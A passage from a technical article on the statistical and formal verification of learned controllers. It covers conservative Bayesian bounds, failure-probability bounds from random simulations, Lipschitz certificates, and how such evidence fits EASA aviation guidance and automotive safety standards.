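The starting probability is also hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that conclusions drawn from tests with few or no failures depend heavily on the assumed prior distribution, which risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

The study instead uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst case for a series of independent tests, including the case with no failures.

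Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a controller fails in at most one run in 1,000, and has no evidence for anything more specific. The controller then completes 300 runs without a failure. How likely is the next run to fail?

- In the best case, the 80% belongs to a controller that never fails and the other 20% to one that always fails. The clean runs rule out the second possibility, so the answer is zero.
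- In the worst case, the 80% belongs to a failure rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 20% to a rate of about 0.46%. A controller with the higher rate would still pass 300 runs about a quarter of the time. The answer is then about 0.13%.

A cautious assessor would report 0.13%. The formula shows which prior is the worst, so the assessor doesn't have to search for it.

### What clean random draws show

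This example concerns how often a controller fails, not whether it can fail. Engineers can also bound the failure rate without a prior if they draw the starting states independently from a fixed distribution.

If a fraction q of the draws leads to a violation, the probability that N draws all come up clean is (1 − q)^N. For q = 1% and N = 300, this is 4.9%. After 300 clean draws, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 1%. The general bound is

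q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N

| Clean draws | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that the controller is safe. If the failure probability were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such batches would contain no failures. No number of failure-free draws can distinguish a controller that never fails from one that fails extremely rarely.

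The bound on failure probability applies only to the distribution that the engineer sampled. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Corso, Moss and colleagues, treats falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities as separate tasks because falsification needs only one violating trajectory, while estimating a failure probability requires a probability model for the disturbances.

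Suppose an engineer draws starting states uniformly, and a car fails from every state in a corner that fills 0.5% of the initial set. All 300 draws would miss this corner with 22% probability. The bound of 1% would be correct for uniform draws, but if half of all real journeys start in the corner, the car fails on half of all real journeys. If no region is more than R times as likely in real use as in the sampling, the real failure probability is at most R times the bound. Here R is 100, which raises the bound to about 100%, so 300 clean draws guarantee almost nothing about real journeys.

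The draws must also be independent. Separate simulations started from randomly drawn states are independent, but successive moments of one drive are not. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results showing that small departures from independence can significantly change a reliability claim.

### Why an optimiser's points don't count

Most falsifiers choose each new simulation based on the previous ones, so their points are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose a falsifier draws 30 starting states at random, then runs 270 more simulations close to the one with the lowest robustness, and finds no violation in any of the 300. Only the first 30 count towards the bound for the initial set, because the other 270 are evidence about one small neighbourhood. The bound is therefore 9.5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent draws would give.

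The guided simulations may well have been more useful, since they tested the most suspicious region, but no general formula turns them into a failure probability. Importance sampling, which reweights the results to correct for uneven sampling, doesn't solve this problem. It multiplies each observed failure by a weight, so without any failures the estimate is zero whatever the weights are.

In software testing, greybox fuzzers use feedback from earlier runs to choose new inputs, so the probability of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk of a guided campaign. An engineer who relies on these estimators might stop when the campaign still needs to run orders of magnitude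 longer to reach the permitted risk.

One proposed upper bound on the risk of failure is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input will reach code that no earlier input has reached. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) had already introduced this probability by comparing software testing to an ecologist's search for new species. For a controller, an engineer could count each new sequence of advisories as a new species. But two encounters with the same sequence can end differently, one safely and one in a collision, so the discovery probability would no longer be an upper bound on that risk.

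A simple solution is to keep the guided search separate from the random test. The engineer runs the search first, fixes the controller, and then tests it on a fresh random batch of simulations, with the batch size chosen in advance. If the controller fails in any of them, the engineer must not just discard the batch and try again. A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing a batch of 300, but a 63% chance of passing at least one of 20 such batches.

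#### Convergence in the limit

Some search methods are proven to converge to the lowest robustness as the number of simulations goes to infinity, so they would eventually find any failing region with nonzero volume. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that global search methods with this guarantee often need many simulations to get close to the minimum.

A convergence guarantee is also easy to obtain. Uniform random search has one, because if each draw finds a failure with probability q above zero, the chance that N draws all miss, (1 − q)^N, goes to zero as N grows. A falsifier that uses nine tenths of its simulations on a useless strategy and the rest on uniform draws has the same guarantee. If one starting state in a million fails, 1,500 simulations with this falsifier include 150 uniform draws, and the chance that all of them miss is 99.985%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about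 30 million simulations. A proof of convergence is therefore no evidence that a search of 1,500 simulations would have found a failure.

### What simulations show about neighbouring states

Simulations can prove something about states between the samples if an engineer knows how quickly the robustness can change. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states. This L is called a Lipschitz constant. If a simulation from x₀ has robustness r, the robustness at any other state x is at least

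r − L × (distance from x₀ to x)

It is therefore positive at every state closer than r/L, so one simulation proves a whole ball of starting states safe.

With the one-neuron controller, each step at most doubles the distance between two states, so two steps multiply it by at most 4, and L = 4. Let the robustness be the lowest value of x along the trajectory, plus 0.9. A simulation from 0 stays at 0 and has robustness 0.9, so every initial state within 0.9/4 = 0.225 of 0 is safe. A second simulation, from 0.4, ends at 0.1 and has robustness 1.0, so every initial state from 0.15 to 0.5 is safe. Together, these two ranges cover the entire safe part of the initial set, which starts just above −0.225.

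#### The number of simulations

The method becomes expensive with more dimensions or smaller margins. With r = 0.1 and L = 10, each simulation covers a radius of 0.01. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the ball is a small cube with sides of 0.02, and covering a cube with sides of 1 takes 50 simulations along each dimension:

| Dimensions | Simulations | Time at 0.01 s each |
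|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 25 s |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 17 hours |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 77 billion years |

With ordinary straight-line distance, a grid would need even more points: 100 million in four dimensions. Engineers can use fewer simulations where robustness is high. If robustness were 0.5 everywhere, 10,000 simulations would be enough in four dimensions. Most of the computation is therefore needed near the boundary between safe and failing states, as it is when a tool splits cells.

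#### L also needs a proof

The samples alone can't establish L, because the robustness may change faster between them. Suppose an engineer tests the one-neuron controller only from positive states, where the robustness is 0.9 + x/4. The samples would suggest L = 0.25. The simulation from 0.4 would then seem to prove that every state within 4 units is safe, including all the states that fail.

Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method that samples the starting states densely, estimates the Lipschitz constant of the robustness, and uses that estimate to certify the states in between. The certificate is only as reliable as the estimate. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) sets its Lipschitz constant to 1 in its neural-controller experiment because the closed loop is stable. Stability does not guarantee this bound in general, since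 two trajectories can move apart before they converge. The paper also suggests computing a bound with a formal method, which engineers would have to do only once.

Bounds obtained by multiplying the growth at each step can quickly become too large to use. If each step can double the distance between two states, the bound after 20 steps is about a million. If the distance grows by at most 10% per step, the bound is 6.7. For controllers that switch between separate instructions, there may be no finite L.

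Another option is to build the limit into a network, as *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does for a network that represents a certificate. The network's design guarantees its Lipschitz constant, which the verifier uses to extend its results to the space between the points it checks.

### What a proof adds to a clean search

Once a sound tool has proved a cell safe, the result of the search there no longer matters. In the unknown cells, the search is the only evidence, so finding no violation supports at most a statistical claim.

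The proof still makes the statistical claim stronger, because it reduces the part of the initial set where failures are possible. Suppose a tool has proved every cell safe except one, and a trajectory starts in the remaining cell with probability 1/8. An engineer draws 300 starting states inside this cell, following the distribution expected in use, and all are clean. With 95% confidence, at most 0.99% of the starts in this cell fail. The cell therefore contributes at most

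1/8 × 0.99% = 0.12%

to the overall failure probability. Since the other cells contribute nothing, 0.12% is also the bound for the whole initial set. Without the proof, it would take about 2,400 clean draws over the whole set to reach the same bound.

If a map has several unknown cells, it is better to sample them together. Suppose there are ten, each with 300 clean draws. For all ten bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the bound to 1.75% per cell. If the engineer instead takes 3,000 draws from the combined cells, in proportion to how often trajectories start in each, and all are clean, a single bound of 0.1% covers the ten cells together.

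These draws should be new, taken after the map is finished. Suppose the controller fails from 1% of the states in each of 1,000 cells, and the falsifier tests each cell with 300 random draws. About 49 cells will show no failures by chance. An engineer who used the same draws to calculate a bound for only those cells would understate their failure probability every time.

The benefit depends on how much of the initial set the tool can prove safe. No tool completed a proof for the competition's docking benchmark, so the whole initial set would be one unknown cell and the bound would be no better than with sampling alone.

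### The strongest claim for a finished map

Let A be the probability of starting in an unsafe cell and U the probability of starting in an unknown cell. Suppose N fresh draws from the unknown cells are all clean. The map then supports this claim about a fixed version of the controller:

1. In the model, every trajectory from a safe cell satisfies the specification for the stated time.
2. Each unsafe cell contains at least one starting state that violates it.
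3. For a starting state drawn from the stated distribution, the probability of a violation within the stated time is at most A + U × (1 − 0.05^(1/N)), with 95% confidence.

For example, if 85% of starts are in safe cells, 2.5% in unsafe cells and 12.5% in unknown cells, 300 clean draws give a bound of 2.5% + 0.12% = 2.62%. This counts every start in an unsafe cell as a failure, which is cautious if the cell contains only one known counterexample. If engineers prevent the controller from starting in the unsafe cells, the bound for the remaining starts falls to 0.13%.

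The first part requires a correct model and a correct proof tool, but no confidence level or distribution. The third part also requires the correct model and proof tool, along with independent draws and accurate values for A and U. An engineer who estimates A and U from data has to allow for the error in those estimates.

Each condition can make a difference:

| Condition | Example of how it can fail |
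|---|---|
| Model | The single pendulum's controller is safe with sample-and-hold control but fails with continuous control. |
| Time | For the one-neuron controller, the starting state −0.125 is safe for two steps but fails at the third. |
| Distribution | A car may start in the unknown cells far more often than the engineer assumed. |
| Controller version | Retraining can change the controller's actions in cells that a tool had proved safe. |

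The bound is also on the probability of failure in a single run. With a bound of 0.12%, the expected number of failures in 1,000 runs could be as high as 1.2.

An engineer can report the result of a guided search alongside this claim, stating the method and budget, but should not use it to lower the bound. Engineers should treat Part-X's estimates the same way, because confirmed violations have contradicted some of its bounds.

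### Use in aviation certification

According to Pedrielli and colleagues, engineers cannot use falsification in certification because it provides no guarantees after a finite number of simulations. A search that finds no violation can still be part of the evidence for safety, especially alongside a proof.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes what it expects from developers in a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It leaves "advanced automation" to a later document and does not yet set binding rules. Several of its objectives concern the kinds of evidence discussed here:

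- **Stability (LM-12).** Developers should verify that disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset the network's output, across all the conditions for which they designed the system.
- **Robustness (LM-13).** They should test the network in adverse conditions, including rare combinations, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and adversarial cases chosen to disturb its behaviour.
- **Completeness (LM-16).** They should confirm that the stability checks covered all the intended conditions and that the performance tests covered every pair of operating parameters.
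- **Conversion (IMP-06).** They should verify that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties.

A falsifier can supply adversarial cases for LM-13. EASA suggests using optimisation-based tools this way, then retraining the network on the cases they find. For LM-12, however, tests that find no violation leave the space between test points unchecked, so a proof over whole cells would be stronger evidence.

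Testing every pair of parameters is a weaker requirement than testing every combination. With six parameters and ten ranges for each, there are a million combinations, but a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover all the pairs. These tests would probably have exposed TaxiNet's problem with shadows, which depended on the time of day and the clouds, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions hold at once.

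EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but says that current research seems limited to "local evaluations". The closed-loop proofs for whole cells go further, though only for small networks. EASA also expects the conversion step to need specific methods, such as formal ones. This step matters for a finished map too, because the proof applies to the network that the tool analysed, which may differ slightly from the one on board.

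EASA also worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace to test formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last (*IPC Project ForMuLA*, 2023). They concluded that formal methods can help meet the stability and robustness objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. The network only informed maintenance on the ground, so the project did not test a proof for a closed loop.

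Binding rules are still in development. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025, covers the same two levels of AI as the concept paper. EASA presents this proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

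### Use in automotive safety cases

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise the main standards for road vehicles:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that are inadequate even without a fault |
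| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety arguments for AI systems in vehicles |
| UL 4600 | How to examine the evidence behind safety claims for autonomous systems |

A learned controller that works as trained but steers into an obstacle has no faulty component, so ISO 21448 is the standard that best fits most failures a falsifier finds. It calls for verification and validation during design and further safety activities once the vehicle is in use.

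The researchers whose work Salako and Muhammad review are sceptical of testing alone. Some argued earlier, on statistical grounds, that road tests cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability that autonomous vehicles need. Another group argues that tests based on traffic scenarios need a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk, and judging how realistic the simulation is. A simulator search that finds no violation leaves the same three questions open.

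Salako and Muhammad also show that the level of detail in the records matters. Their example is a monitor that can override an autonomous car's planned action. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can't tell whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Even cautious assumptions about the missing details can lead to "dangerously optimistic conclusions". Engineers should therefore record the kind of failure each counterexample showed, even if they later fixed it and the final search found no violation.

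They restrict their example to one software version and one set of conditions: dry city roads by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at speeds of 10 to 15 m/s. A claim based on a map of cells needs equally specific limits. Some evidence may remain useful after a software update. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying it over, but these rely on assumptions such as the new version being an improvement, which retraining a network doesn't guarantee.

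They also describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers put vehicles into service in stages. Each stage allows only as much exposure as the existing evidence supports, and safe operation then provides evidence for the next stage. For a learned controller, the first stage could permit only starting states in the safe cells, with a monitor that switches to a simpler controller everywhere else.
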